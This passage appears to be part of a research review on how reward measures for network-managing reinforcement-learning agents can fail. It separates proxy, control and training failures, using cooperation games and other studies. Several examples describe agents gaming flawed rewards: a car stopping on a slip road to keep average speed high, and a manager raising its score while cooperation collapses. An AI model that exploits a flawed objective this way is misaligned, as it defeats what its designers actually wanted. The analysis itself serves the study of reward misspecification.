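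A moderate constant avoids both mistakes. The complete network of cooperators scores higher than the chain of defectors if *a* is above about 0.21, and the sparse network of cooperators scores higher than the complete network of defectors if *a* is below about 3.29. The random start with ten of each type scores higher than the chain of defectors only if *a* is above 1.58. However, the game does not determine which constant is right.

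### What is the absence of a link worth?

A plain sum counts an absent link as 0, so the constant decides how each kind of link compares with no link:

| Added to every payoff | Link between two cooperators | Mixed link | Link between two defectors | Changes that raise the sum at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −4 | −6 | Cutting any link |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −4 | Linking cooperators, cutting all other links |
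| 2.5 | 4 | 1 | −1 | Linking cooperators to anyone, cutting links between defectors |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Linking cooperators to anyone |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 | Adding any link |

The last column does not include later effects. Where agents imitate one another, a mixed link that raises the sum now may later turn a cooperator into a defector.

Some versions of the game assign a payoff to not playing. *Cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game with probabilistic abstention* (2018) describes the optional prisoner's dilemma, in which both players receive a fixed "loner's payoff" if either abstains. Giving two unlinked agents a loner's payoff of −4 each would change the ranking of networks in the same way as adding 4 to every payoff in the game.

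Summing the original payoffs assumes that having no contact is worth 0, which is as much as exploiting a cooperator and more than cooperating with one. Adding 4 to each payoff makes having no contact as bad as being exploited.

Either assumption could be right for some real group. If links are contacts that spread a disease, and the payoffs count the harm, then a missing link is no loss, and the sparse network of defectors is better off than the dense network of cooperators. But if links stand for trade or friendship, the sum leaves out the harm of losing them.

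Economists who study how networks form usually write this value into the model. In a well-known model by Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky, each agent gains b(1) from every direct neighbour and a smaller amount b(2) from every agent two steps away, and pays c for each of its links. As Heydari and colleagues recount, the network with the highest total is then always complete, empty or a star, in which one agent has a link to everybody and the others have no further links. *The Strategic Formation of Multi-Layer Networks* (2015) gives the exact limits for n agents:

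- The complete network is best if c < b(1) − b(2).
- The star is best if c lies between b(1) − b(2) and b(1) + (n − 2)b(2)/2.
- The empty network is best if c is higher still.

With 20 agents, b(1) = 1 and b(2) = 0.5, the best network is complete when a link costs less than 0.5 and empty when it costs more than 5.5. Changing the link cost alone can therefore change the best network from complete to empty, even though these agents face no dilemma and never defect. In Chen and Heydari's network game, every link produces a net loss, so the empty network has the highest plain sum of payoffs.

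Experiments on cooperation often use a game in which a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a larger benefit, and two defectors neither gain nor lose anything. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* defines the game this way. So does *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), where cooperators pay 0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour 0.1. Cutting a link between two defectors then leaves the total payoff unchanged, so a manager can't improve its score by cutting links in a group where everyone defects.

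Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that learning programs normally count everything after the end of a task as zero. A program therefore overvalues the states in which the task ends if all rewards are negative, because zero is better than anything it can earn by carrying on, and undervalues them if all rewards are positive.

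This problem does not arise if links carry only information. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), a manager decides which of ten language-model agents can see which others' past actions, using a limited number of links. The manager maximises the group's total payoff over 20 rounds, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per round. Every agent receives a payoff in every round regardless of its links, so removing a link can change the total only by changing how the agents behave.

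### Is cooperation the goal or the proxy?

Some researchers would object that cooperation is the proxy here and total payoff the proper goal. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) states that research on cooperation often overlooks social welfare. The best evidence for this objection comes from Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*. They modelled 50 agents who all play the prisoner's dilemma with one another and mostly copy the more successful ones. Some agents also give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors or reward cooperators. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward did, but a lower total payoff, because it reduces the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished agent.

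Han and colleagues found a similar gap when an outside institution paid for the incentives. In one case, the institution spent 1 point for every 0.7 points that a cooperator received. Total payoff, after subtracting what the institution spent, was highest when only about half of the agents cooperated. In another case, each point spent on punishment took 3 points from a defector, and the total was highest at about 80% cooperation. In both cases, raising cooperation further used up more points than it added.

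These results are a good reason not to treat the cooperation rate as the goal without further argument. They give less support for using a plain sum of payoffs as the goal of a manager that cuts links. Everyone plays everyone else in this model, so the number of interactions never changes, and the constant that causes the trouble in a network cannot affect which state has the higher total. Someone who accepts total payoff as the goal still has to decide what agents gain or lose when they stop interacting.

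### Averaging over links

Dividing the total by the number of links removes the constant's effect on the ranking, since adding *a* to every payoff raises every network's score by 2*a*. With the original payoffs, any network of defectors scores −6 per link and any network of cooperators scores −1, so the average always ranks full cooperation above full defection. Dividing by the number of agents, as Chen and Heydari do when they report their results, does not help because the number of agents never changes.

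The average has a flaw too, because it ignores how many links the network has. If a manager could disconnect agents, it could leave two cooperators linked to each other and isolate the other 18 agents, and the network would score −1, the same as a complete network of 20 cooperators. Requiring a connected network rules out this case, but 20 cooperators with 19 links would still score the same as 20 with 190.

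A manager can also raise the average without changing anyone's behaviour, by cutting the links that score worst. Once every agent defects, agents that learn only by imitation cannot rediscover cooperation, so the average stays at −6 whatever the manager does. Cutting links would still raise the plain sum, but it would not bring cooperation back.

### Why agents with few links look worth copying

The constant also affects the agents, because each of them compares its own total with a neighbour's. Take the cooperator from the earlier example of a sparser network, with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, but suppose that the defector now has only one other neighbour, who also defects:

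| | Links | Total | Average per link | Total with 4 added to every payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 4 | −5.5 | −1.375 | 10.5 |
| **Defector** | 2 | −3 | −1.5 | 5 |

The cooperator has a higher payoff per link than the defector. But each link has a negative payoff and the cooperator has twice as many links, so its total is lower, and it will start to defect if it compares itself with the defector. With 4 added to every payoff, the cooperator has the higher total, and the defector would copy it instead.

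With the original payoffs, a defector with at most two links will never copy a cooperating neighbour. The cooperator loses 4 points on the link they share, so its total is −4 at best. The defector loses nothing on that link and at most 3 points on its other one. A manager that cuts links between defectors therefore raises the group's total but makes those defectors harder to turn back into cooperators.

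The general formula is in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2009). If every payoff is multiplied by α and then raised by β, an agent with k links and a total of Π ends up with

Π′ = αΠ + βk

If all agents have the same number of links, the last term is the same for everyone, so it doesn't change any comparison. Otherwise, a positive β favours agents with many links and a negative β favours agents with few.

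In simulations, shifting every payoff by a constant can have a large effect on cooperation. Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci, in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, studied the prisoner's dilemma on networks of 10,000 agents in which a few hubs have very many links. Subtracting 1 from every payoff reduced cooperation. Adding 5 made the outcome unpredictable, with high cooperation in some runs and mass defection in others.

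A constant subtracted from every payoff can also stand for the cost of keeping up a link. Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, charged each of 5,000 players a cost h per link, in a game where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0 before the cost. The players had eight links on average. When every player had exactly eight, the cost made no difference. On networks with hubs, there were three ranges:

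- Below h = 0.24, hubs earned the most, their neighbours copied them, and cooperation spread from hubs that cooperated.
- From 0.24 to about 2, hubs earned less than players with few links and began to copy them. The hubs' benefit to cooperation shrank and then disappeared.
- Above about 2, players with few links kept their original types for a very long time, simply because they lost less by playing less.

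Dividing Chen and Heydari's payoffs by 2.5 and adding 1.2 converts them to this scale, with mutual cooperation worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Their game therefore corresponds to a link cost of 1.2, in the middle range. The match is rough, because the limits come from a slightly different dilemma, much larger networks and a gentler imitation rule, but it suggests that cooperators in their game get little help from being well connected. Masuda also notes that when links are very costly, players would all have to become loners if they could cut their own links. A manager that maximises the plain sum would push them to the same state.

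Two common remedies both change which agents look successful. One is to compare agents by their average payoff per link. Tomassini and colleagues found that this makes the constant irrelevant, but also lowers cooperation on networks with hubs to about the level found on regular and random networks. Luthi and colleagues object that averaging prevents well-connected agents from earning more than others and makes agents very vulnerable to defecting neighbours that have only one link. A defector whose only neighbour cooperates gets the highest possible average, so it looks well worth copying.

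Luthi and colleagues propose measuring each payoff from the minimum a player can guarantee itself by playing safe, which in the prisoner's dilemma is the payoff for mutual defection. For Chen and Heydari's payoffs, this means adding 3 to each. In the example with four links and two links, the cooperator then scores 6.5 and the defector 3, so cooperation spreads. Designers who want to leave the agents' behaviour unchanged can correct only the manager's score, by adding 6 points for each link. They would still need a reason to believe that having no contact is as bad as mutual defection.

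### Did the manager maximise a plain sum?

Chen and Heydari say that the manager's objective is social welfare, but they don't give a formula for the reward. The manager's reported behaviour gives some clues to it. The clearest come from games with an imitation probability of 0, where agents never change type and the manager can affect welfare only through the links.

Two connected networks each contain ten cooperators and ten defectors, and every defector has a single link, to a cooperator. In the first network, nine links join the cooperators in a tree. In the second, the cooperators have all 45 possible links among them.

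| Network | Plain sum | Average per link | Sum with 1 added to every payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tree | −49 | −2.58 | −11 |
| Dense core | −85 | −1.55 | 25 |

Of all connected networks, the thin tree has the highest plain sum. Each extra link between cooperators lowers the total by 1 point in every later round. Adding one can still raise the total if it lets the manager cut a worse link without disconnecting the network, but this would justify only a few additions. But Chen and Heydari report that the manager added links between cooperators until the cooperators formed a dense core. They explain this by saying that such links benefit social welfare. They also write that welfare is lowest when everyone defects, which is true of the plain sum only if the number of links stays the same.

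An average per link would explain the dense core, but not why the manager kept cutting links after all the agents had become defectors, since every such network scores −6 per link. A sum with a constant between 0.5 and 2 added to every payoff would explain both, because links between cooperators would then raise the score and all other links would lower it. This is a guess, and the manager may instead have been trained on the plain sum without learning to maximise it.

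The problem remains even under the reading that fits best. With 1 added to every payoff, the complete network of cooperators scores 190 and the chain of defectors scores −80, so the sum ranks these two networks correctly. But the random start with ten cooperators and ten defectors scores −167.5, so a manager that took the group from there to the chain would raise its score by 87.5 even though every cooperator disappeared.

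## Did the measure fail, or was the manager too weak or badly trained?

A score that rises while every cooperator disappears suggests a bad measure. A manager rewarded for exactly what its designers wanted could also end up with 20 defectors if it had too little power to stop defection or never learned to use the power it had. The final network may look the same in each case, so identifying the cause requires knowing what other policies the manager could have followed.

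### Three ways to end up with few cooperators

Suppose the designers want as many cooperators as possible among 20 agents, and the manager's reward is a welfare measure. The manager has at most three policies to choose from:

| | Welfare measure | Cooperators at the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 50 | 3 |
| **Policy B** | 70 | 15 |
| **Policy C** | 90 | 2 |

- Proxy failure: all three policies are open to the manager, and it settles on C. Going from B to C raises the measure by 20 and costs 13 cooperators.
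- Control failure: the manager's lever does not allow B. No other policy keeps more than three cooperators, whatever the manager maximises.
- Training failure: the lever allows only A and B, and the manager settles on A. B is better even by the manager's own measure, but training did not find it.

These failures can also add up. Let G° be the best value of the goal that unlimited power could achieve. Among the policies open to the manager, let π_G be the best by the goal and π_M the best by the measure, and let π̂ be the policy it learned. Then

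G° − G(π̂) = [G° − G(π_G)] + [G(π_G) − G(π_M)] + [G(π_M) − G(π̂)]

The brackets are the losses from too little control, a bad proxy and bad training, in that order. Suppose unlimited power could keep all 20 cooperators, all three policies are available, and the manager settles on A. The loss of 17 cooperators then splits into 5 + 13 − 1. The last term is negative because the badly trained manager missed the most harmful policy, which better training would have led it to choose, leaving the group with one fewer cooperator.

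### A test for each failure

People often judge a reward function by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this cannot separate a reward that misses what people want from a training process that failed to maximise it. In a simulated group, designers can separate them by changing one thing at a time:

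| Suspected failure | What to change | What to keep | Sign of that failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Reward the goal itself | Lever, training method | The goal improves and the old measure falls |
| Control | Give the manager more power | Reward, training method | The goal improves |
| Training | Search for a better policy | Reward, lever | The measure rises |

The search for a better policy is easiest when the problem is small enough to solve exactly. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, describes a teaching tool in which a program learns to cross a grid of 25 squares. It earns 10 points at the goal square and normally loses 10 if it falls into a pit. When students change the pit's reward to +5, the program dives into pits because it hasn't explored enough. The best policy under that reward still goes to the goal. With the tool's discount factor of 0.95, the trip to the goal is worth 6.38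 points from the start, and by the same arithmetic the nearest pit is worth about 4.0. At +20, the pit is worth about 16.9, and diving into it is the best policy.

Nobody can solve Chen and Heydari's game of 20 agents this way, because 190 possible links and the types of 20 agents allow 2²¹⁰ states. A group of five has at most 32,768 states, which a computer can handle easily. But a sparse network of defectors can outscore a complete network of cooperators only in groups of more than 12.

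Rewarding the goal itself creates a different problem, because the goal may be harder to learn from. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy-gradient training, a common method for language models that makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. In the simplest case they analyse, the pull towards an output is its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a mediocre output has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 30%, the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, and all others earn nothing. The average reward is 0.16, so the pull towards the mediocre output is 0.102 and the pull towards the best one is 0.0084, about a twelfth as strong. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time, and that wrongly giving such outputs a low reward can speed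 up progress. Their proofs cover simplified policies and not deep Q-learning, but the problem seems to apply more widely, so a good policy may still exist even if a manager trained on the goal does badly.

More power can also make things worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained programs on nine flawed rewards, and in five cases more capable programs did worse on the true objective. In one test, a program controlled a car joining a busy road. The true objective included short average journey times, but the reward used average speed instead. Small models learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. This kept average speed high because the more numerous cars on the main road never had to slow down, but the stopped car never finished its journey. In another traffic test, giving the program finer control over acceleration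 left its score on the flawed reward about the same and lowered the true reward. If giving a manager more power raises the measure and harms the goal, the measure was already flawed, and the manager had been too weak to exploit the flaw.

Any of these tests can also mislead if designers train only one new manager. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that a learned reward can seem fine with the policy trained alongside it but fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. The paper recommends making retraining a regular part of evaluation.

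### Was one link per round too few?

Chen and Heydari blame the all-defector outcome at an imitation probability of 1 on the manager's limited authority of one link per round.

The manager was plausibly too weak, because it changes only one link per round. A random start with ten agents of each type has about 50 links between cooperators and defectors. Cutting them all would take about 50 rounds, half the game, and by then every cooperator had defected. Under the imitation rule as written, the manager is even further behind. A cooperator has a 53% chance of comparing itself with a defector, and the defector has the higher total about nine times in ten, so about five of the ten cooperators should switch in the first round.

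However, switching looks slower than that in the published results. With an imitation probability of 0.5 and 13 cooperators, the same calculation predicts about two switches in the first round alone, but in Chen and Heydari's example only three had switched by the middle of the game. Imitation in the simulation may have been slower than the written rule implies. If so, one link per round was less of a handicap than it seems.

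Research on agents that choose their own partners also suggests that the speed of link changes matters. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, simulated 1,000 agents with an average of 30 links each. An agent with a defecting partner could try to move that link to one of the partner's other neighbours, and was more likely to succeed if it had a higher total payoff than the partner. Cooperators died out when links changed slowly, but took over completely when links adapted more than about four times as fast as behaviour, even in the harshest version of the dilemma. The threshold was higher when agents had more links. The total number of links never changed, so this result doesn't depend on what a missing link is worth.

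Under the rule as written, Chen and Heydari's manager changes one link for every 20 comparisons at an imitation probability of 1, and one for every ten at 0.5. Both rates are far below Santos and colleagues' threshold, yet ten cooperators survived in the example at 0.5, so the threshold does not carry over unchanged. A manager that sees the whole network can pick the most useful link, and it needs to do less with only 20 agents that have about ten links each.

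Chen and Heydari never tested the explanation directly. Their method has a setting, K, for how many of the chosen agent's links the manager may change each round, and they kept it at 1. They varied only how often agents imitate, which changes the manager's influence relative to the agents but also changes the game itself. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they still stress the manager's authority level as a way to prevent "agent rebellion or collapse", though the simulated agents have no way to rebel.

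### The missing experiment

To separate a control failure from a proxy failure, someone would have to train the same two-step manager on the number of cooperators in each round, still with one link per round and an imitation probability of 1. They would then score both managers on cooperation and on the original welfare measure:

| Cooperators under the new manager | Its welfare score | Diagnosis |
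|---|---|---|
| Many survive | Lower than the original manager's | Proxy failure |
| Many survive | Higher than the original manager's | Training failure, because the original manager missed a better policy by its own measure |
| None survive | Either | Control failure, unless training on cooperation also failed |

If no cooperators survived, the next step would be to raise K to 2, 5 or 10 under each reward. Survival at a higher K would support Chen and Heydari's explanation. It would be better to train several new managers per setting than one, since Chen and Heydari's averages over 1,000 test games even out chance differences between games but not between training runs.

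A manager trained on cooperation might not fail. The earlier cooperator with a total of −5.5 is about to defect, because its defecting neighbour has a total of −3. That neighbour has only one other link, to a defector. If the manager links the neighbour to another defector, the neighbour's total falls to −6, and the neighbour would then copy the cooperator instead. This move lowers the plain sum by 6 points that round. A manager that maximises the plain sum would make it only if it had learned to predict a larger gain later, whereas one trained on cooperation would lose no reward by making it.

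Both explanations can also apply to the same game. Suppose no policy could have saved the cooperators when the manager could change only one link per round. Its limited authority still cannot explain why the network shrank from about 95 links to about 20, because the manager could have left those links alone. If the designers also wanted the agents to stay in contact, the loss of cooperation was a control failure and the loss of contact was a proxy failure.

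Under the plain sum, the highest-scoring connected network of 20 cooperators has only 19 links. A manager given enough authority to reach it might restore cooperation but leave the network as thin as before.

### A manager that shares out resources

A game with a different lever provides a much clearer case of training failure. Qin, Zou and Wang, in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated 50 agents with four neighbours each on average. Every agent is the centre of a local pool that it shares with its neighbours, so an agent with four neighbours belongs to five pools. In each round:

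1. Cooperators pay about half of their resources into their pools, and defectors pay nothing.
2. Each pool grows by 50%, up to a limit that rises with the square of its number of cooperators. For a pool of five agents, the limit is 250 if all cooperate and 10 if only one does.
3. The manager divides each pool among its members. It cannot change links or tell anyone to cooperate.
4. Agents use up some of their resources, and may copy a neighbour whose income minus contributions was higher.

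An agent with too few resources cannot cooperate, which Qin, Zou and Wang call a poverty trap. An agent with four neighbours needs at least 5 units to cooperate.

They first tried two fixed rules. Under equal sharing, cooperation and resources fell to nearly zero because defectors gained more than cooperators. When everyone cooperates, agents with four neighbours settle at about 443 units each. If one agent then stops contributing, it still receives 160 units per round. A neighbour receives about 214 if the two have no neighbours in common, but contributes 224, so it loses about 10 units and will almost certainly copy the defector.

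Under proportional sharing, agents receive resources in proportion to what they contributed, so defectors receive nothing. Cooperation rose quickly for about ten rounds but ended near 50%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. An agent with four neighbours that starts with 20 units and keeps defecting drops below 5 units after four rounds, and then can't cooperate even if cooperators are doing better.

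The trained manager did much better than either rule. In 200-round games on networks with a few highly connected hubs, it raised cooperation to nearly 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Even if everyone cooperated, sharing every pool equally on such networks would be expected to give a coefficient no lower than about 0.28, because well-connected agents belong to more pools.

The manager was rewarded only for the average resources per agent in the next round, not for cooperation or equality. Qin and colleagues note that a high average can coexist with great inequality. If everyone cooperates and every pool is at its limit, the steady-state average on a network with four links per agent is about 443 however the manager divides the pools.

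This success depended on how they trained the manager. They used up to three "teachers", which are fixed sharing rules that controlled some of the training games. Two were equal and proportional sharing. The third, which they took from an earlier experiment with people, shares almost entirely by contribution until a pool is nearly full and then moves towards equal shares. At 90% of a reference level, about a quarter of the pool is shared equally, and at half that level almost none is. In some versions, the manager was also rewarded for imitating its teachers during the first half of training. Qin and colleagues trained eight managers per version and counted a run as successful if cooperation exceeded 90%:

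| Teachers | Imitation | Successful runs | Mean cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 of 8 | 5.2% |
| All three | No | 0 of 8 | 24.4% |
| Equal and proportional | Yes | 0 of 8 | 61.1% |
| All three | Yes | 7 of 8 | 94.4% |

The measure, the manager's powers and the game were the same in every version, so neither a bad measure nor a lack of power can explain the collapse without teachers. The managers without teachers also scored badly on their own measure, because pools with so few cooperators can hardly grow. They would have scored higher by sharing in proportion to contributions. But early mistakes can reduce cooperation so much that the manager rarely gets data on what a better policy would achieve.

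The successful manager also had a training failure. On newly drawn networks, in games of 20,000 rounds instead of 200, its results eventually declined on two of the four network types, and inequality rose. Qin and colleagues condensed its behaviour into a simpler rule that mixes proportional sharing, equal sharing and leaving resources with the agent at the centre of the pool. The mix depends on how rich the pool's members are and how many neighbours the central agent has. This rule kept cooperation and resources high on all four network types, so there was a better policy by the same measure.

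Average resources could still be a bad measure in a slightly different group. Suppose five agents are all neighbours, four of them cooperate, and the manager gives the defector everything the cooperators don't need. With Qin and colleagues' parameters, the average could settle at about 990 units, more than twice the 443 with full cooperation. It could be higher because cooperators put half of their resources into pools that may already be full, while a hoarding defector uses up only about 5% of its own per round. Imitation rules this out in their game, because the hoarder would gain about 199 units per round and each cooperator only about 17, so the cooperators would soon copy the hoarder. If agents rarely imitated one another, a better-trained manager might find this policy.

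The table classifies the main outcomes:

| Outcome | Failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Heydari: the flat manager does no better than chance with 20 agents | Training | The two-step manager scored higher with the same measure and lever |
| Chen and Heydari: all agents defect | Probably control | Defection spread faster than the manager could cut links, but nobody has tested more authority or a reward for cooperation |
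| Chen and Heydari: about 75 of 95 links disappear | Proxy, if the designers value contact | The manager had the power to keep the links |
| Qin and colleagues: cooperation collapses without teachers | Training | Managers with teachers succeeded with the same measure and lever |
| Qin and colleagues: the trained manager declines on new networks | Training | A simpler rule did better with the same lever |
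| Pan and colleagues: the car stops on the slip road | Proxy | Smaller models merged, with a lower score but shorter journeys |

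## Does separating defectors protect cooperation, or only improve the score?

Separating defectors from cooperators can both protect cooperation and improve the score, which makes the two effects hard to tell apart. In Chen and Heydari's example with an imitation probability of 0.5, the manager mainly cut links between cooperators and defectors, and 10 of the 13 cooperators remained. But under a plain sum of payoffs, each of those cuts also added 4 points per round to the score, whether or not it kept anyone cooperating.

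### The case for separation

Cooperators do well among cooperators and badly among defectors. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* measures how far a network keeps the two apart by its assortment, which is the average share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours minus the same share for a defector. Call these shares x_C and x_D. If everyone has k neighbours, and a cooperator pays c per neighbour to give each of them b, a cooperator earns k(b·x_C − c) on average and a defector earns k·b·x_D. Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors if

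x_C − x_D > c/b

With McKee and colleagues' cost of 0.05 and benefit of 0.1 per neighbour, a cooperator earns more than a defector with the same number of neighbours only if the share of its neighbours who cooperate is more than 50 percentage points higher. For example, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 0.2 per round, while a defector with one cooperator among its four neighbours earns 0.1. Cooperation then spreads if agents copy whoever earns more.

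The other argument for separation is that exclusion gives defectors a reason to change. *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado, 2023) defines ostracism as connecting to cooperators and disconnecting from defectors. A defector that loses its cooperating partners loses what it gained from them, and may start to cooperate to get them back.

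Some evidence from people supports this. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a public-goods game, in which players pay to benefit others. They added bots that saw only their own part of the network and influenced whom people chose as partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% with bots designed to support clusters of cooperators. Bots that played tit-for-tat, copying what the other player did last, achieved less.

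Ueshima and colleagues tested whether ostracism creates cooperation or only preserves it. They had two agents learn to play the prisoner's dilemma from their own rewards, over 200,000 games of ten rounds each. The agents also learned when to keep or cut the link between them, and without a link both earned nothing. When both agents learned from scratch, cooperation did not emerge even if they could cut the link in every round. When one agent always cooperated, the other learned to exploit it unless the agents could reconsider the link in every round; every other round was not enough. Fixing one agent's policy to ostracism did not produce cooperation by itself. Agents learned to ostracise after they had learned to cooperate, and ostracism then reinforced the existing cooperation.

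In Chen and Heydari's game, a defector earns as much from a missing link as from a link with a cooperator, so the threat of exclusion gives it no reason to cooperate. Separation can still protect the cooperators.

### What a split does to the total

In McKee and colleagues' game, a link between two cooperators adds 0.1 to the group's total per round, since each gains 0.05. A link between a cooperator and a defector adds 0.05, because the defector gains 0.1 and the cooperator loses 0.05. A link between two defectors adds nothing.

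Take 16 players, of whom 12 cooperate and four defect, and arrange them in three ways. In the first, everyone has a link to everyone. In the second, the cooperators all have links to one another, and each defector has links to six cooperators and to no defectors. In the third, the cooperators and the defectors form two fully linked groups with no links between them. The last two columns compare the totals under the two sets of payoffs:

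| Arrangement | Each cooperator earns (McKee) | Each defector earns (McKee) | Total (McKee) | Total (Chen and Heydari) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 0.35 | 1.2 | 9 | −294 |
| Defectors attached to cooperators | 0.45 | 0.6 | 7.8 | −162 |
| Two separate groups | 0.55 | 0 | 6.6 | −102 |

Each agent behaves the same way in every row. With McKee and colleagues' payoffs, separating cooperators from defectors makes each cooperator better off but lowers the group's total by more than a quarter. With Chen and Heydari's payoffs, the same split removes almost two thirds of the group's losses. Chen and Heydari's rule against disconnected networks would require keeping one link between cooperators and defectors, which would make the total −106.

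A manager that maximises the plain sum therefore has an immediate reason to separate defectors in one game and an immediate reason not to in the other. In McKee and colleagues' game, a complete collapse of cooperation also always shows in the total, because a group in which everyone defects scores 0 however many links it has. Nothing like the chain of defectors that outscored a dense network of cooperators can occur there.

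Partial losses of cooperation can still go unnoticed. The total in this game is 0.05 times the number of links cooperators have, counting a link between two cooperators twice. A fully linked group of 16 with 12 cooperators scores 9, the same as a group of 16 cooperators with 90 links. A manager could therefore make up for some lost cooperation by giving the remaining cooperators more links.

### A manager that kept defectors connected

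McKee and colleagues tested their manager on people who played for real money. The main experiment had 768 participants in 48 groups of 16, and each group played 15 rounds. In every round, players chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or none. The manager then recommended links to make or break, and players could refuse.

McKee and colleagues introduce the manager as maximising cooperation, but their methods describe its reward as "a combination of capital level and recommendation quality" and leave the details of both parts to a supplement. Capital is what the players accumulate from their payoffs, so total payoff was one part of the reward. The experiment therefore can't show what a manager trained on total payoff alone would have done.

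Groups started with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%. By the last round, the four conditions had moved far apart:

| Who changed the links | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (static network) | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| A rule that clusters cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| The trained manager | 13 | 77.7% |

The clustering rule first recommended cutting links between cooperators and defectors, then forming links between cooperators, along with a few random changes. It slowed the decline of cooperation but did not stop it, and it finished only about four points above random recommendations. So separation gave cooperation some protection, but a manager that relied on it less did much better.

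The trained manager treated the three kinds of link very differently:

| Link between | Added to the total per round | Recommended if missing | Recommended cutting if present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 0.1 | 99% | 3% |
| A cooperator and a defector | 0.05 | 58% | 50% |
| Two defectors | 0 | 0% | 100% |

In the first four rounds, the manager sent each defector an average of 1.4 recommendations per round to link to cooperators. In the last four, it sent 0.9 and recommended cutting more of the links between cooperators and defectors. This produced a core that was 96.7% cooperators, with defectors mostly at the edge of the network. The defectors at the edge were still connected, typically to few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated.

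If the manager cut links between defectors to raise capital, the gain had to come later, from defectors who began to cooperate once they no longer had defecting neighbours. It is harder to explain by capital alone why the manager became more likely to cut mixed links as the rounds went on, because each cut immediately loses 0.05 of capital and fewer rounds remain in which to earn it back. For a cooperator with 13 links, cutting one would recover that loss in the next round only if it raised the player's chance of cooperating by about a twelfth, for instance from 85% to above 92%. That is possible, but the part of the reward for recommendation quality may also have contributed.

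### Was it the treatment of defectors or the number of links?

To test whether this pattern explained the manager's success, McKee and colleagues wrote a simple rule, called "encouragement", that imitates it. The rule uses only the two players' latest choices and the round number. It recommends cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in round 1 and 72.2% in the last round. In 14 new groups, it raised cooperation about as much as the trained manager did and clearly beat the clustering rule. This makes the comparison with clustering fairer than it first appears, because a simple rule had the same advantage without deep learning.

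Both successful managers also produced dense networks, and some groups under the trained manager ended up with every possible link. To test whether more links alone could keep people cooperating, McKee and colleagues used a "neutral" manager that produced a similar number of links without regard to who cooperated, and cooperation declined. Another manager made the network as dense as it could, and cooperation fell about twice as steeply as in static networks.

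In this game, adding a link never lowers the total payoff in the current round, and raises it whenever at least one of the two players cooperates. A manager that maximised only the current round's total would therefore behave much like the one that maximised density, and would destroy the cooperation its score depends on. Rewarding a manager with the total can produce a good policy here, but only if the manager learns to account for how its links affect people's later choices.

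The evidence against clustering is weaker than the evidence for encouragement. McKee and colleagues tested their clustering rule on only 11 groups, and cooperation fell. Shirado and Christakis's bots also supported cooperative clusters, but they raised cooperation by 19 points. Those bots played the game themselves, whereas McKee and colleagues' rule sent players recommendations from outside it. A better design for separating people may well exist.

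### People did not simply copy whoever earned more

Cooperation rose under the trained manager even though defectors, on average, never earned less than cooperators, and it fell under the clustering rule while the defectors' advantage gradually disappeared. If people had copied their more successful neighbours, as Chen and Heydari's agents do, cooperation should have fallen under the manager and risen under the clustering rule. McKee and colleagues suggest that a wish to be fair or to conform probably explains part of people's behaviour.

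McKee and colleagues fitted the simulated players used in training to the choices of people in the comparison groups. A simulated player's chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours it had, the number and share of them who cooperated, and a personal disposition, but not on anyone's earnings. The manager therefore learned to influence players who respond to what their neighbours do, and what it learned also worked on real people.

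*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (2021) supports a different explanation. Based on 237 public-goods games, it concludes that people learn from their payoffs. On this view, some participants cooperate at first because they are unsure how the game works, and stop once they see that cooperating lowers their payoff. This fits the decline in static networks well, but not the rise under the trained manager, because cooperating remained the less profitable choice throughout. Both explanations may be partly right, in which case how well separation works would depend on the balance between them.

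The arrangements of 16 players show why this balance matters. Under McKee and colleagues' payoffs, cooperators earn less than defectors both when everyone is linked (0.35 against 1.2) and when the defectors are attached to the core (0.45 against 0.6). Cooperators that copy higher earners would therefore start defecting in both cases. Only the split would prevent this, because the cooperators would have no defectors to copy. The four defectors would have no cooperators to copy either, so the number of cooperators would stay at 12.

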